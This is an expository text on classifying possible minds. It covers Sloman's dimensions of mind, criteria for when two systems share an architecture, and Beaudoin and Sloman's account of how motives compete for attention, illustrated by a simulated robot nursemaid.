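Dogs follow a pointing finger and tend to beg from people who can see them. A dog might do this because it represents what a person sees, or because it has learnt that food tends to come from people who are facing it. The two explanations predict much the same everyday behaviour, so specially designed experiments are needed to decide between them.

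Dogs generally fail to recognise themselves in a mirror, although a test based on smell may suit them better. Neither test would settle the table's entry for self-awareness, because both can show only whether a dog recognises its own body, whereas Sloman's stricter criterion requires it to observe its own thinking.

### Dependencies between the dimensions

If all fifteen dimensions were independent yes-or-no properties, there would be 2^15, or 32,768, possible combinations. This figure is only a reference point, because the complexity of stored instructions is not a yes-or-no property and "quantitative or structural" is not a property of minds. The count is also too high because some properties presuppose others.

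Meta-motives presuppose self-awareness, for example, because a mind cannot want to stop wanting cigarettes unless it can represent its own wants. A mind can therefore have neither property, both, or self-awareness alone, but not meta-motives alone. Ruling out one of these four combinations reduces the total by a quarter, to 24,576.

On Sloman's strict definition, self-awareness in turn requires parallel working, because one part of the system has to observe while others keep working. Only four of the eight combinations of the three properties are then possible: none of them, parallel working alone, parallel working with self-awareness, and all three.

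The distinction between distributed and fundamentally parallel systems is a further restriction because it doesn't apply to serial systems. On these four dimensions, a serial system has only one possible combination. A parallel system has six, because it can be of either kind and can have any of the three remaining combinations of self-awareness and meta-motives. That makes seven out of sixteen. With the other eleven dimensions free, the total is 7 × 2^11, or 14,336, so the three dependencies remove more than half of the original combinations.

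Changing a definition can create or remove a dependency between dimensions. If any test of an internal value counts as self-awareness, a serial program can have it. Movement seems to require a connection to the environment. A clockwork mouse, which moves without sensing anything, is a counterexample unless pushing against the floor counts as a connection.

The argument against a single scale weakens as more of the properties depend on one another. If each property presupposed the one before it, the fifteen properties would allow only sixteen combinations, and minds could be ranked from lower to higher, as they traditionally were. The dependencies above fall well short of that, but fifteen properties make 105 pairs, and some of the other pairs may be linked in practice even if not in logic. For example, a creature that understood false beliefs but could never postpone a goal is conceivable,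 but it may have had no way to evolve.

### What the list leaves out

The fifteen labels follow no obvious principle. They include ways of differing, features of processing, a property of bodies and many abilities. This is less of a fault in a sketch than in a finished classification, and Yampolskiy describes the 1984 paper as setting out a task for several disciplines, not completing it. In 2010 Sloman still thought researchers lacked a good set of concepts for describing and comparing designs.

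The selection favours human beings. The adult human has a "yes" in every row of the table, and so is at the top of the partial order. This would change if the list included more things that machines do better. The writer Kevin Kelly's taxonomy, which Yampolskiy reprints, includes minds with access to their own source code and minds that can clone themselves, neither of which is possible for a human being. A row for exact copying would put even MYCIN ahead of the doctors who consulted it, since anyone with a suitable computer could run a duplicate. Such dimensions would have supported Sloman's claim about many extremes better than most of the fifteen do.

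Learning is the most surprising omission, since it is different from re-programming. Programmers could rewrite MYCIN's rules, but the program learnt nothing from its patients. A dog learns from experience, although nobody can install a new program in it. Patrick Roberts, whose taxonomy is also in Yampolskiy's survey, listed whether a mind's behaviour changes with experience as a separate question. Without learning, the list describes minds as they are at one moment. Sloman later remarked that what people can be aware of soon after birth differs from what they can be aware of one, five or fifty years later. One person would therefore occupy a series of positions on the map, and a full account would have to explain how a mind gets from one to the next.

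The list has little about bodies. A thermostat and a dog are both connected to their surroundings, but much of what the dog learns and wants depends on its nose, muscles and stomach. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's classification, also in Yampolskiy's survey, distinguishes minds that control one body from minds that control several, or a changing number. A program that steered a fleet of delivery vans might be a single mind in many places at once, which the label "moving" would not capture.

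The only social dimension is modelling others, which covers just part of social life. Ants cooperate on a large scale without, as far as anyone knows, representing what other ants believe, while a chess program predicts its opponent's moves but does not cooperate. Bach includes communication and cooperation in his list of human abilities, and Roberts asks whether a mind can share its beliefs and recognise its own kin. A social species might need all of these abilities, but a mind could have any of them without some of the others.

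### Abilities or architectures

Most of the fifteen dimensions classify what a system can do, such as make logical inferences, model others, delay goals or change plans. More than one mechanism can produce each of these abilities, just as a seed-hiding bird might find its seeds using either a map or a set of snapshots. Whether a system works serially or in parallel is a matter of architecture, and so is the distinction between distributed and fundamentally parallel systems. The form of the stored instructions and whether they can be changed are at least partly architectural.

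The list is therefore more useful for the survey of abilities Sloman wanted than for the explanations meant to accompany it. His later grid for sorting mechanisms, the CogAff schema, comes closer to classifying architectures. The computer scientist Jon Doyle had a similar ambition in *The Foundations of Psychology*, where his subject was "all possible organizations for minds" rather than the findings of psychology as a discipline.

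The fifteen dimensions often give different organisations the same place, so they do not classify organisations completely. PROSPECTOR, an expert system of the same period that assessed sites for mineral deposits, would get much the same entries in the table as MYCIN. Yet MYCIN held its knowledge as separate rules and worked backwards from a goal, while PROSPECTOR used a network of linked hypotheses, in which new evidence could change the probabilities of many hypotheses.

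## When two systems count as having the same architecture

Systems as different as MYCIN and PROSPECTOR can have nearly the same entries on Sloman's dimensions, so a map of architectures needs some other rule for deciding when two systems occupy the same point.

### Identical answers by different methods

Suppose two programs multiply whole numbers from 1 to 12. One looks up the answer in a table of all 144 products. The other uses repeated addition, so for 7 × 8 it adds eight sevens. Both programs always give the same answers. On an ordinary computer, though, the lookup program takes about the same time on every question, while the adding program takes longer on 7 × 12 than on 7 × 2. Faults also affect them differently, since a wrong entry in the table spoils one answer, but a fault in the addition spoils nearly all of them.

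Two programs are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also compute those outputs in the same way. The philosopher David Buller defines strong equivalence more exactly in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Each intermediate state of one program must correspond to exactly one state of the other, and whenever one program moves between two states, the other must move between the corresponding states.

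Buller applies this to an example from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. A computer given a number from 1 to 5 returns the same number, but given 6 it returns 126. It might be calculating (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, or it might be adding 2n − n to the product instead of n. Flanagan thought both descriptions should count as explanations of what the computer does. Buller objects that they describe different sequences of states, so they can't both be true of the same calculation.

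Buller is right about the logic, but a definition that treats two systems as different because of a needless doubling and subtraction may be too fine-grained for a map of minds. It also doesn't specify what counts as a single step, since a processor might have one instruction that does the doubling and subtraction together.

### Pylyshyn's functional architecture

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the Canadian cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn tried to settle what counts as a single step. He used "functional architecture" to mean the basic operations, memory and other resources that a system's programs run on. This is narrower than Sloman's "architecture", which includes the part of a chess player that watches the clock. For Pylyshyn, that part may be just another program. He held that a system runs an algorithm directly only if its functional architecture has a basic operation for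 each of the algorithm's steps.

Looking up a product in a table in one step, for example, requires an operation that fetches an entry by name. Ordinary computers have this operation, but the machine Alan Turing described in 1936, which moves along a tape one square at a time, does not. The tape machine could imitate it, but Pylyshyn reckoned that the number of steps would grow with the square of the number of entries, so doubling the table would roughly quadruple the steps. He concluded that the tape machine would be simulating a machine that runs the lookup algorithm, not running the algorithm itself.

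Pylyshyn therefore proposed comparing how the work grows as the input changes, rather than the total amount of work. Under this test, which he called complexity equivalence, a fixed series of steps counts as one step, but a loop does not if the input determines how often it repeats. The two multiplication programs fail the test, while Flanagan's two formulas pass because adding 2n − n takes the same small amount of extra work whatever n is. Pylyshyn considered complexity equivalence necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence, and he acknowledged that computer science had no developed theory of when two algorithms are the same. His test also separates two programs that search the same list in different orders, although many theorists would say that they use the same algorithm.

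Psychologists cannot read a person's program, so they measure reaction times. Buller describes a 1966 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later he showed them a single digit and asked whether it had been on the list. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time, so people were apparently not checking the whole list at once. The digit's position in the list made no difference to the response time, which suggests that they always searched to the end rather than stopping when they found it.

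Reaction times can mislead, however. The psychologist James Townsend pointed out in the 1970s that a search of all the digits at once could produce the same times if the digits had to share a limited capacity. Buller goes further, arguing that we can't use reaction times to count mental steps. Time is a property of physical events, and most functionalists hold that different kinds of brain event can carry out the same mental step on different occasions, so there is no reason to expect the step to always take the same time. Buller concludes that research on mental procedures has to go together with research on the brain, which Sloman had thought premature.

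Pylyshyn had partly anticipated this. He agreed that the idea of a mental step doesn't determine how long the step takes, but thought the simplest steps might take roughly constant times, and that agreement between reaction times and other kinds of evidence would support this. Assuming roughly constant times is reasonable for members of one species doing one task, but much less safe when comparing a person with a machine or an octopus.

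### The test of beliefs

Pylyshyn's other test was whether a process changes in a rational way when the person's beliefs change. If it did, he called it "cognitively penetrable" and excluded it from the functional architecture. The functional architecture is supposed to explain how beliefs and goals produce behaviour, so it can't depend on what a person believes.

Pylyshyn applied this test to mental images. Someone who imagines moving an object may take longer if they believe it is heavy. He argued that the extra time comes from what the person knows about heavy objects, so it is not evidence about a built-in mechanism for moving images. By contrast, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with differently angled arrowheads still look unequal to people who have measured them. Whatever produces the illusion is therefore a good candidate for part of the functional architecture.

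Critics objected that beliefs affect nearly everything in the body. Believing that one is in danger speeds up the heart, for example, but nobody thinks the heart draws inferences. Pylyshyn replied that such effects do not count, because the faster heartbeat does not follow logically from what the person believes. This seems right, but it means that applying the test requires judgement. Another difficulty is that experimenters observe only the whole person, so a change in behaviour may come from a component other than the one they are testing.

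The boundary has also been hard to locate in practice. In 1984 Pylyshyn thought that beliefs clearly influence what people see things as, but that they cannot affect an early part of perception. In *Is vision continuous with cognition?* (1999), he argued that a substantial early stage of vision is impenetrable to beliefs and other cognition. The philosophers Stokes and Bergeron argue that beliefs and other mental states do sometimes penetrate perception.

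Pylyshyn was writing about human beings, and his test is less useful for possible minds in general. He did not attribute beliefs to thermostats, because physics explains what they do, so the test can't divide a thermostat into architecture and program. If a machine rewrote its own basic operations whenever it learnt of better ones, those operations would depend on its beliefs, and one would have to look for its functional architecture in whatever did the rewriting.

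### Doyle's equivalence classes

Jon Doyle approached the question mathematically and wanted to characterise "the equivalence classes of possible minds". In *The Foundations of Psychology* (1982), he called the study of all possible minds "cognitive science". By the time he published a revised version in 1991, he had renamed the field "rational psychology", a term he had used since 1983. He chose the name by analogy with rational mechanics, the mathematical study of force and motion.

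An equivalence class is a group whose members all count as the same in some respect. Sharing a birthday, for example, divides people into 366 groups. These groups don't overlap because the relation is transitive, meaning that if Ann shares a birthday with Bob and Bob with Carol, then Ann shares one with Carol. Living within a mile of each other isn't transitive, since a chain of neighbours can stretch across a country. Being nearly alike isn't transitive either, so dividing things into equivalence classes requires an exact standard of sameness.

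Doyle's standard was isomorphism, a one-to-one matching that preserves structure. One of his examples of a very simple mind was a soda machine. Suppose a drink costs two coins. The simplest machine needs only two states, "nothing paid" and "one coin paid". A second machine also records whether it has sold an odd or an even number of drinks, so it has four states and is not isomorphic to the first. But if we ignore the sales record, two of its states correspond to each state of the simpler machine, and every change of state still matches. Mathematicians call such a matching a homomorphism. Doyle expected to find one between a detailed theory of a particular person's mind and a general theory of human minds.

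The example also shows why Doyle treated minds as relative to theories. The four-state machine realises both the two-state theory and the four-state theory, and in his terms these are different minds. He defined a possible mind as any "narrowly realized" theory. A theory is narrow if it refers only to what is inside the system. It can include someone's belief that a shop is open, but not whether the shop is open.

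He proposed to classify minds by the kinds of component they have (such as beliefs and desires, or Freud's ego and id), how complex they are, whether a computer could realise them, and whether each state allows only one successor. These criteria fall far short of describing each mind uniquely, which was his goal. Two deterministic programs could have the same kinds of component and be equally complex without being isomorphic.

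The definition is also so broad that, as Doyle acknowledged, it counts the universe, the American economy and *Hamlet* as minds, provided that somebody has a correct theory of how each is organised inside. He had mixed feelings about this, but argued that a science of minds must include pointless cases to explain what makes them pointless. This is a fair defence of a starting point, but it means that his equivalence classes would be classes of organised systems in general, and picking out the minds among them would take a further criterion.

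### Many processes at once

The soda machine is in exactly one state at a time. Early functionalists often pictured the mind the same way, as a system that moves from one total state to the next. Sloman thought this was badly wrong. In a 2003 paper, he and his colleague Ron Chrisley contrasted it with what they called virtual machine functionalism, the view that a mind consists of many processes that run at the same time and affect one another. Each has its own states, and some may have little or no effect on outward behaviour. A person can be hungry, halfway through a sentence and worried about money all at once, and each state can change while the others continue.

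Under virtual machine functionalism, two systems have the same architecture only if their parts and connections match, as well as their states. The four-state soda machine could use a four-position wheel that turns one place for each coin, or two switches, one recording whether a coin is waiting and the other whether sales are odd or even. The two designs go through matching total states in the same order, so they are isomorphic. But if the sales switch jams, the machine with switches still sells drinks correctly, whereas if the wheel jams, the other machine stops working.

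Describing a system by its parts also requires listing far fewer states. Ten processes with four states each have only 40 states, but these combine into 4^10, or 1,048,576, total states. And if the processes run without a common clock, it may not be clear what the "next" total state is.

Matthias Scheutz makes a related point in the volume edited by Wyatt and colleagues. One can treat the connection between short-term and long-term memory as a single property, "having two memories connected in this way", but the description then no longer lets one pick out the parts or the relation between them. The same is true of any list of dimensions that records only which abilities or parts a mind has.

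### Logan's formal analysis

In the same volume, Brian Logan asks what it would take to prove that an agent has a particular architecture. He treats a program as a transition system, a set of states and the permitted moves between them, and an architecture as the set of all transition systems that obey certain constraints. A property belongs to the architecture if it holds in every one of these systems.

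Logan's main example is SimpleAPL, a small language for writing agents that have beliefs, goals and plans. After each action, a SimpleAPL agent updates its beliefs and deletes any goals it now believes it has achieved. Logan proves that such an agent can't have a goal that it already believes to be true, or drop a goal until it believes the goal has been achieved. Such proofs can show that two architectures differ. For example, an agent that abandons a hopeless search for its keys does not have the SimpleAPL architecture, at least if "goal" means the same thing for both agents.

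To prove that two programs share an architecture, we have to translate each program into the architecture's terms. Logan imagines a program with two variables, x and y. We might read x = 1 as "the agent believes p" and y = 1 as "the agent has the goal q", and treat several small steps of the program as one action. If, under this translation, the program's starting states and all its later moves match those of some system that the architecture permits, the program implements the architecture. Two programs have the same architecture if both can be translated in this way.

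Logan accepts that one program can implement several architectures, so more than one description of its architecture may be correct. He also warns against careless translations, such as one that credits an agent with every logical consequence of its beliefs. That translation describes a different agent, because the original may believe two facts without having drawn the conclusion that follows from them.

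Translations need limits, because with enough freedom one can translate almost anything into anything else. Egan's *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science* recounts how the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that every physical system implements every computation. One could label a stone's successive states "nothing paid", "one coin paid" and so on, and call the stone a soda machine. Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2002) answers that the system's causal structure must mirror the structure of the computation. The stone fails this test because it would have gone through the same states if nobody had paid. Logan's requirement that the translation cover all of a program's moves, including those it would make in other circumstances, has a similar effect.

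Logan says that his approach makes it possible to verify whether two programs have the same architecture. By his definition, two architectures described in the same terms are equivalent if their constraints permit exactly the same transition systems, but he doesn't prove equivalence for any pair. Such proofs are possible in some cases, and for small finite systems a computer could check every state. But no method works for all programs, because a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, even whether they always give the same outputs.

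### Classification without distance

Two systems can therefore have the same architecture only relative to a level of description. The soda machines with two and four states are the same if we consider only payments and drinks, but different if we include the sales record. The wheel and the switches are the same unless we describe their parts. A more detailed description can split a class of systems into smaller ones, but the most detailed description would put every physical object in a class of its own. The right level depends on what one wants to explain. Someone studying why machines break down needs to distinguish the wheel from the switches, while a customer does not.

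Systems that a classification by timing groups together can be separated by a classification by parts, and vice versa, so the levels do not always run from coarse to fine. Logan reports a comparison of two agents with the same rules and the same observations. One acted on newer information first, the other on older information, and they reached conclusions at different times. A description that includes timing distinguishes these agents, but a list of their rules does not. Conversely, the wheel and the switches have different parts but might take exactly the same time.

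None of this measures how far apart two minds are, so it can't show that a dog's mind is closer to a human mind than to a thermostat. The simplest measure would count the dimensions on which two minds differ, but the count depends on which dimensions are listed. Replacing "models others" with separate entries for modelling beliefs, goals and perceptions could triple the distance between two minds that differ only in this respect.

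Another way to compare two designs is to count the changes needed to turn one into the other. Adding a sales switch to a two-state soda machine might be one change, or dozens if the engineer has to make the switch from wire and springs. Removing the switch might be easier than adding it, in which case the distance between the designs would depend on which one we start from. One can also measure the length of the shortest program that converts one system's description into the other's, but this length depends on the reference machine, as it does in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. A short program can also convert a system into one with very different abilities.

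Pylyshyn, Doyle and Logan proposed standards for deciding whether two systems have the same architecture, but no measure of how far apart different architectures are. "Space" can still be the right word, since mathematicians use it for many structured sets that have no defined distance. Particular comparisons can also be informative if the people making them state which differences count and how much. But nobody has yet given a good reason to prefer one weighting for all possible minds, so the gap between two points on a drawn map of them means something only if the mapmaker says how differences were weighted.

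## How motives compete for attention in Sloman's architecture

The 1984 list records whether a mind can delay a goal or choose among several, but not the mechanisms it needs to do so. Sloman had been working on that question since the 1970s. In answer, he and his colleagues developed an account of what happens to a motive from when it arises until the mind acts on it or gives it up.

### Simon's design problem

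In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser criticized existing computer programs because none served several motives at once, as human activity almost always does. Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, thought the description was fair but that the problem could be fixed. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), he described what these programs lacked.

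Most of these programs worked through a hierarchy of routines. A program for walking to the 1400 block of a street would alternate between a routine for walking one block and a routine for crossing an intersection. The routine for walking one block would itself alternate between left and right steps. Every action would serve the goal at the top, and nothing in the program would make the walker stop for a drink or dodge a falling branch.

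Simon believed that the human nervous system is also basically serial, because people can attend to only a few things at a time. A serial system can still serve many goals by putting them in a queue, as long as no goal stays at the front forever. He listed four ways work on a goal can end: the system achieves it, achieves it well enough (which he called "satisficing"), runs out of time, or runs out of methods to try. A single goal can also contain several requirements. Someone who wears a dinner jacket to eat roast beef is satisfying both hunger and custom, and Simon saw no reason to single out one of them as "the goal".

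Queuing works only if the goals together take up a small part of the time available and each arises early enough. An animal that usually needs four hours to find water must become thirsty more than four hours before it would die of thirst. Even then, queuing fails when a predator appears, because the animal would finish drinking before running away.

Simon therefore added an interrupt system, which he hoped would also explain much emotional behaviour. Some process must watch for urgent needs while the main work continues, and be able to interrupt that work. These needs may come from a sudden outside event (such as a loud noise), from the body, or from a memory that makes the person anxious.

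In an online discussion about twenty years later, Sloman credited Simon with the key idea of his own 1987 paper, "Motives, Mechanisms and Emotions". But Simon used "motivation" to mean whatever controls attention at a given time, whereas Sloman thought a motive could exist without getting any attention. On Sloman's view, a mind therefore needs a way to decide which motives get attention. Simon came close to this idea when he predicted that making a rat hungrier would make it harder to distract, which implies that the threshold for interruption rises with the strength of the current drive.

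### From motive to action

Sloman developed his account in chapter 6 of his 1978 book, in a 1981 paper with Monica Croucher, and in the 1987 paper. Luc Beaudoin, his doctoral student at Birmingham, combined this work in Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*. They added two conditions to Simon's problem: an agent never knows everything relevant about the world, and some events happen too fast for it to think through the consequences.

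Suppose a man is on the phone with his doctor, hearing test results, when he sees a library book that is due back today. A motive generator, a mechanism that creates new motives when it detects certain conditions, produces an unrelated motive, to return the book. Sloman and Croucher (1981) pointed out in the abstract of *Why robots will have emotions* that triggering a motive generator can disturb processes that other motives have started.

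The new motive has a degree of insistence, a quick, rough measure of how strongly it tends to capture attention. An attention filter compares the motive's insistence with a threshold. During the call the threshold is high, so the filter blocks the motive and the man goes on listening. When he hangs up, the threshold falls and the motive gets through. A smoke alarm would have triggered a motive insistent enough to get through at once.

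Insistence has to be a rough estimate of a motive's importance, because to find out exactly how much returning the book matters, the man would have to stop listening and think about it, which is the interruption the filter exists to prevent. The filter will therefore sometimes let through a trivial motive or block a vital one, and a better design could not eliminate these errors as long as the estimate has to be quick.

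Once the motive gets through, the man can assess it more carefully. Beaudoin and Sloman distinguished several questions he might ask:

- How important is it? A goal can matter in itself, or only as a means to something else. If the man could renew the loan online, returning the book today would not be very important, even if avoiding a fine were.
- How urgent is it? If the library closes at six and it is now a quarter to, he has fifteen minutes before it is too late. A fine that grows each day gives the goal a more gradual urgency. Urgency can also fall and rise again, as it does for planting seeds, which depends on the season.
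- What will it cost? The cost includes the time needed to make a plan as well as the time and effort needed to carry it out.
- Is there an opportunity? If he has to go to the chemist next door to the library anyway, the cost of returning the book falls.

These assessments are also partly guesswork when time is short, but they are separate from insistence. The wish to look at a ringing phone can be very insistent and turn out not to matter, while the wish to save for old age can be important but, for many people, not at all insistent.

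The man may choose between two motives with a motive comparator, a mechanism or rule that ranks one above the other. One of his comparators might put keeping promises before avoiding inconvenience. Sloman called motives, comparators and generators all "motivators" because they help produce or select actions. A meta-motive, such as the wish to stop putting off errands, differs from a comparator because it is a motive, so it can conflict with other motives and be overridden.

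If the man decides to return the book, the motive becomes an intention. But the order of the stages can vary. He may plan the trip before deciding whether to make it, and an insistent enough motive can reach planning without any assessment. Because assessing one goal leaves less time for planning another, he also has to decide what to think about first, which Beaudoin and Sloman called "deliberation scheduling".

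The plan need not be complete before he acts on it. He can set off towards the library and choose a route as he walks. People can often produce some sort of plan immediately and a better one with more time, whereas most planning programs of the period produced nothing until they had finished. Beaudoin and Sloman similarly criticized Prolog, a logic-based programming language, because it processes goals in the order it encounters them and has no way to skip those too difficult to be worth attempting unless a programmer adds one.

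On the way, the man sees that a neighbour has fallen on the ice. This creates a new motive that interrupts the errand, and he needs to store the old intention so he can return to it. Before resuming, he should also check that the plan still makes sense, because the library may have closed.

Finally, suppose his wife phones to say that she has already returned the book. He should abandon that goal and any actions that served only that goal, but he should still take the walk because he has to go to the chemist. To do this he needs a record of which actions serve which motives, which Beaudoin and Sloman called an "action-motive index". A program with one top-level goal needs a similar record for its subgoals, but the record is harder to keep when the goals are independent.

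Several of these processes have to run at the same time. The man must watch the pavement, walk, and think about the chemist, and still be able to notice a fallen neighbour. Sloman called this "coarse-grained parallelism" because only a few large activities need to run at once, not thousands of small ones. Simon had already noted that a fast serial processor could do this by switching between watching and working.

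### The robot nursemaid

Sloman described a simulated nursery in an unpublished 1986 note to see whether the account was specific enough to guide a program. He and Beaudoin specified it in detail in 1991. A nursemaid, a stationary machine outside the nursery, has to keep as many robot babies as possible out of danger. It cannot see or touch them, so it depends on robot nannies to signal problems and carry out its orders.

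The nursery has play areas separated by fences and walls, with ditches around the outside. The babies can fall into the ditches, run out of battery power or become ill. They also become violent when too many of them share an area, and a violent baby must spend time alone to lose the habit. Dead babies must be removed promptly because they make the others more likely to fall ill.

Most of the difficulty comes from shortages. An ordinary nanny can carry only one baby, while a strong nanny can carry two babies or one other nanny. Nannies' batteries also run down, and faster when they are carrying something, so two ordinary nannies may have to carry a third. The infirmary can reasonably hold three babies, and recovery slows if there are more. It works only while a nanny is there, so treating even one injured baby takes a nanny away from other duties.

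Nannies can see through fences but not walls, can't talk to one another, and move between sections of the nursery only on the nursemaid's orders. The nursemaid's picture of the nursery is therefore always incomplete. The nursemaid must sometimes infer that something is wrong, for example when no nanny has reported seeing a particular baby for some time.

Each signal includes a number for its intensity, which the sender calculates by a simple rule and which serves as the basis for insistence. The signal for a baby near a ditch gets more intense as the baby approaches the ditch, and the signal for a robot with a low battery gets more intense as its charge falls. The signal for a dead robot always has the same high intensity.

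In a short example from Beaudoin and Sloman, the nursemaid learns that an area is overcrowded, with an intensity of 3, and that a baby's battery is low, with an intensity of 4. It deals with the overcrowding first. While it is considering the battery, it realises that an old baby is missing. This problem has an intensity of 5 and interrupts its thinking about the battery. It asks all the nannies what they can see, makes a note to send out a search if the baby does not turn up, and returns to the battery problem. It sends the baby with the low battery to the recharge point and moves another baby out of the same area to prevent new overcrowding. Meanwhile, it overlooks another baby whose battery is low.

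### Three problems and one filter

The example from 1991 gives intensities but no thresholds, so it does not show the filter at work. The following version uses invented numbers. The nursemaid is planning how to relieve an overcrowded area where a fight is likely. Its threshold is 7, so signals with an insistence above 7 get through. Three signals arrive at once, about a baby near a ditch, an injured baby and a baby with a low battery.

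| Stage | Threshold | Baby near ditch | Injured baby | Low battery | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning for the overcrowded area | 7 | 9 | 5 | 3 | Baby near ditch |
| After finishing that plan | 4 | Safe | 5 | 3 | Injured baby |
| A little later | 4 | Safe | In infirmary | 5 | Low battery |

At the first stage the nursemaid suspends its plan and orders the nearest nanny to pick up the baby by the ditch and carry it to the middle of the area. It doesn't need a complete plan for this. Before the nursemaid returns to the overcrowded area, it has to check the suspended plan, because that plan may have required the nanny that is now carrying the baby.

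When that work is finished, the threshold drops to 4, and the repeated signal about the injured baby gets through. The infirmary already has three patients, so the nursemaid can either take out the one that has recovered most or let all four recover more slowly. A comparator may help, since under the specification the nursemaid should prefer older, faster and healthier babies, other things being equal. By the third stage, the low battery is serious enough to get through too.

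Without a filter, the nursemaid would have to assess all three signals before choosing. If each assessment took two units of time and the baby would reach the ditch in five, the nursemaid would finish after six units, one too late. With the filter, it assesses only one signal and can give the order after two units.

The filter also has drawbacks in this example. A strong nanny, if free, could have carried the injured baby and the baby with the low battery together, but the nursemaid was not yet considering the battery when it planned the trip to the infirmary, so it missed this option. If the battery had run down quickly, the baby might also have died before its signal reached 4.

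Sorting the signals by insistence could not replace the filter, because it would determine which problem comes next but not whether the current one should stop. A designer could add a rule that a problem interrupts only if it is more insistent than the current one, but that rule would be a filter whose threshold always equals the current task's insistence. Sloman's filter is more flexible because its threshold can rise at a delicate point in a plan even if the task is no more insistent than before.

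### From design to program

In 1991 Beaudoin was still writing the program. *Computational Modelling Of Motive-Management Processes* (Sloman, Beaudoin and Wright, 1994) described the wider Birmingham project as still in progress. Beaudoin's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents*, developed the proposal into a more detailed design called NML1, which builds on an existing agent architecture, the Procedural Reasoning System. The thesis presents a broad design and discusses its weaknesses, but it does not include a finished nursemaid program whose performance one could measure.

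Ian Wright, another student on the project, did produce a running program, MINDER1, which he and Sloman described in 1997. It looks after a simpler simulated nursery and includes motive generators, insistence and a filter with a variable threshold. It shows that these parts can work together, but not that people have such a filter. In *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (1996), Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin explicitly declined to claim that their architecture was part of the causal structure of the human mind. They called it an early stage in the search for a better one.

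The numbers are the weakest part of the design. In the nursery, programmers choose the rules for calculating intensity and can adjust those rules until the nursemaid copes. Nobody has done that for a person, so the account needs another mechanism to set insistence and correct it with experience. In *Perturbance*, a later set of slides with Hyniewska and Hudlicka, Beaudoin was still asking how minds manage insistence.

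Other researchers on software agents made some of the stages more exact. In 2014 James Harland and colleagues gave formal rules for how agents adopt, suspend, resume and drop goals. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents* (BDI stands for beliefs, desires and intentions) points out that these rules leave open how an agent decides when to make each change. Beaudoin and Sloman had concentrated on those decisions, though with much less formal precision.

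### Ranking motives without a single score

Beaudoin and Sloman's filter uses a numerical measure, insistence, only to select which motives get considered. They argued that what happens afterwards often doesn't depend on a score. They rejected the assumption, held by many psychologists, that motives compete by numerical strength, with the strongest winning.

They argue that a fact can settle a decision without anyone first turning it into a quantity. They imagine an administrator who won't tolerate discrimination on irrelevant grounds, and who opposes a proposal on noticing that it would lead to such discrimination. One could represent this rule as an enormous or infinite weight, but the administrator need not have weighed anything.

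Their other argument is that motives often have only a partial order. A swim may serve a person's health, while a friend's party serves their friendships. As with navigation and language, there is no fixed weight for each concern, so the swim and the party remain unranked, although both may rank above an evening of television.

They then claimed that a common scale would make people's preferences transitive, which in fact they are not. This is a different point, because partial orders are transitive too, so preferences that run in a circle are as much a problem for them as for scores. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky found some evidence of such preferences in students who chose the larger prize when two gambles had nearly the same chance of winning, but the better chance when the difference was large. A series of small steps therefore led them to a gamble that they would have rejected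 in favour of the first.

The standard reply comes from decision theory. Suppose that, for any two options on a finite list, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and that these preferences are transitive. We can then score each option by counting how many options on the list, including itself, it is at least as good as. The person always prefers the option with the higher score. For example, if they prefer the swim to the party and the party to the television, the three options score 3, 2 and 1. So anyone who satisfies the two conditions chooses as if they were maximising this score.

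This score ranks the options but doesn't show how far apart they are. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a more informative score, called a utility function, from choices between gambles. Their method requires two further conditions, independence and continuity. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. The administrator may well violate continuity by refusing to accept even the smallest risk of discrimination for any benefit.

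The partial order already breaks the requirement that the person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them. Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent, though a defender of utility might argue that whatever people end up doing reveals what they preferred. If the swim and the party had equal scores, a slightly warmer pool would make the person prefer the swim. Someone who still can't decide after hearing about the pool does not have equal scores for the two. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a utility function can avoid contradicting such incomplete preferences, but it also ranks pairs that the person does not.

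Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem describes only choices, not the mechanism that produces them. A nursemaid that followed a list of rules could have the same utility function as one that calculated a score for every option. The theorem is therefore compatible with Sloman's view of the architecture and gives no reason to expect a common score anywhere inside a mind.

*Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021) makes a stronger claim that would contradict that view. It argues that a person must have a mechanism that can weigh any behaviour against any other that might replace it, and that options compete on the basis of prospective reward. Something has to decide between going to the pool and going to the party, since a body can't do both at once, but a fixed rule, a threshold or the order in which the motives arose could do this without a common measure. Experiments would have to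 show whether human brains use a common measure, and the answer for people would still not hold for every possible mind.

The nursemaid also seems to have one top-level goal, because its designers gave it the task of securing the well-being of as many babies as possible. But Beaudoin and Sloman listed it as having many independent motivators, including one for each baby. Both descriptions are accurate. The designers chose these rules to serve the single aim, but the nursemaid does not derive its goals from that aim. When a baby approaches a ditch, a nanny's signal produces the goal of moving that baby, and no part of the system has to work out how this will affect the total number of babies kept well.

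### Architecture-based motivation

Sloman generalized this distinction in a 2009 article, "Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation". On the reward-based view, an agent wants something because it expects some benefit, such as pleasure, relief or a signal that its designers have defined as a reward. Sloman thought many researchers took this view for granted. He proposed that a motive can also arise simply because the architecture contains a mechanism that produces it in certain circumstances. Such a mechanism works like a reflex, except that it produces a goal instead of a movement. The agent must still work out how to achieve the goal, which may take considerable intelligence.

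A kitten that chases a piece of string is a possible example. The chase gives it practice in hunting, but the kitten need not know this or expect anything from catching the string. It wants the string because of a mechanism that makes kittens chase small moving things. Evolution could have favoured this mechanism because the practice helped kittens later in life.

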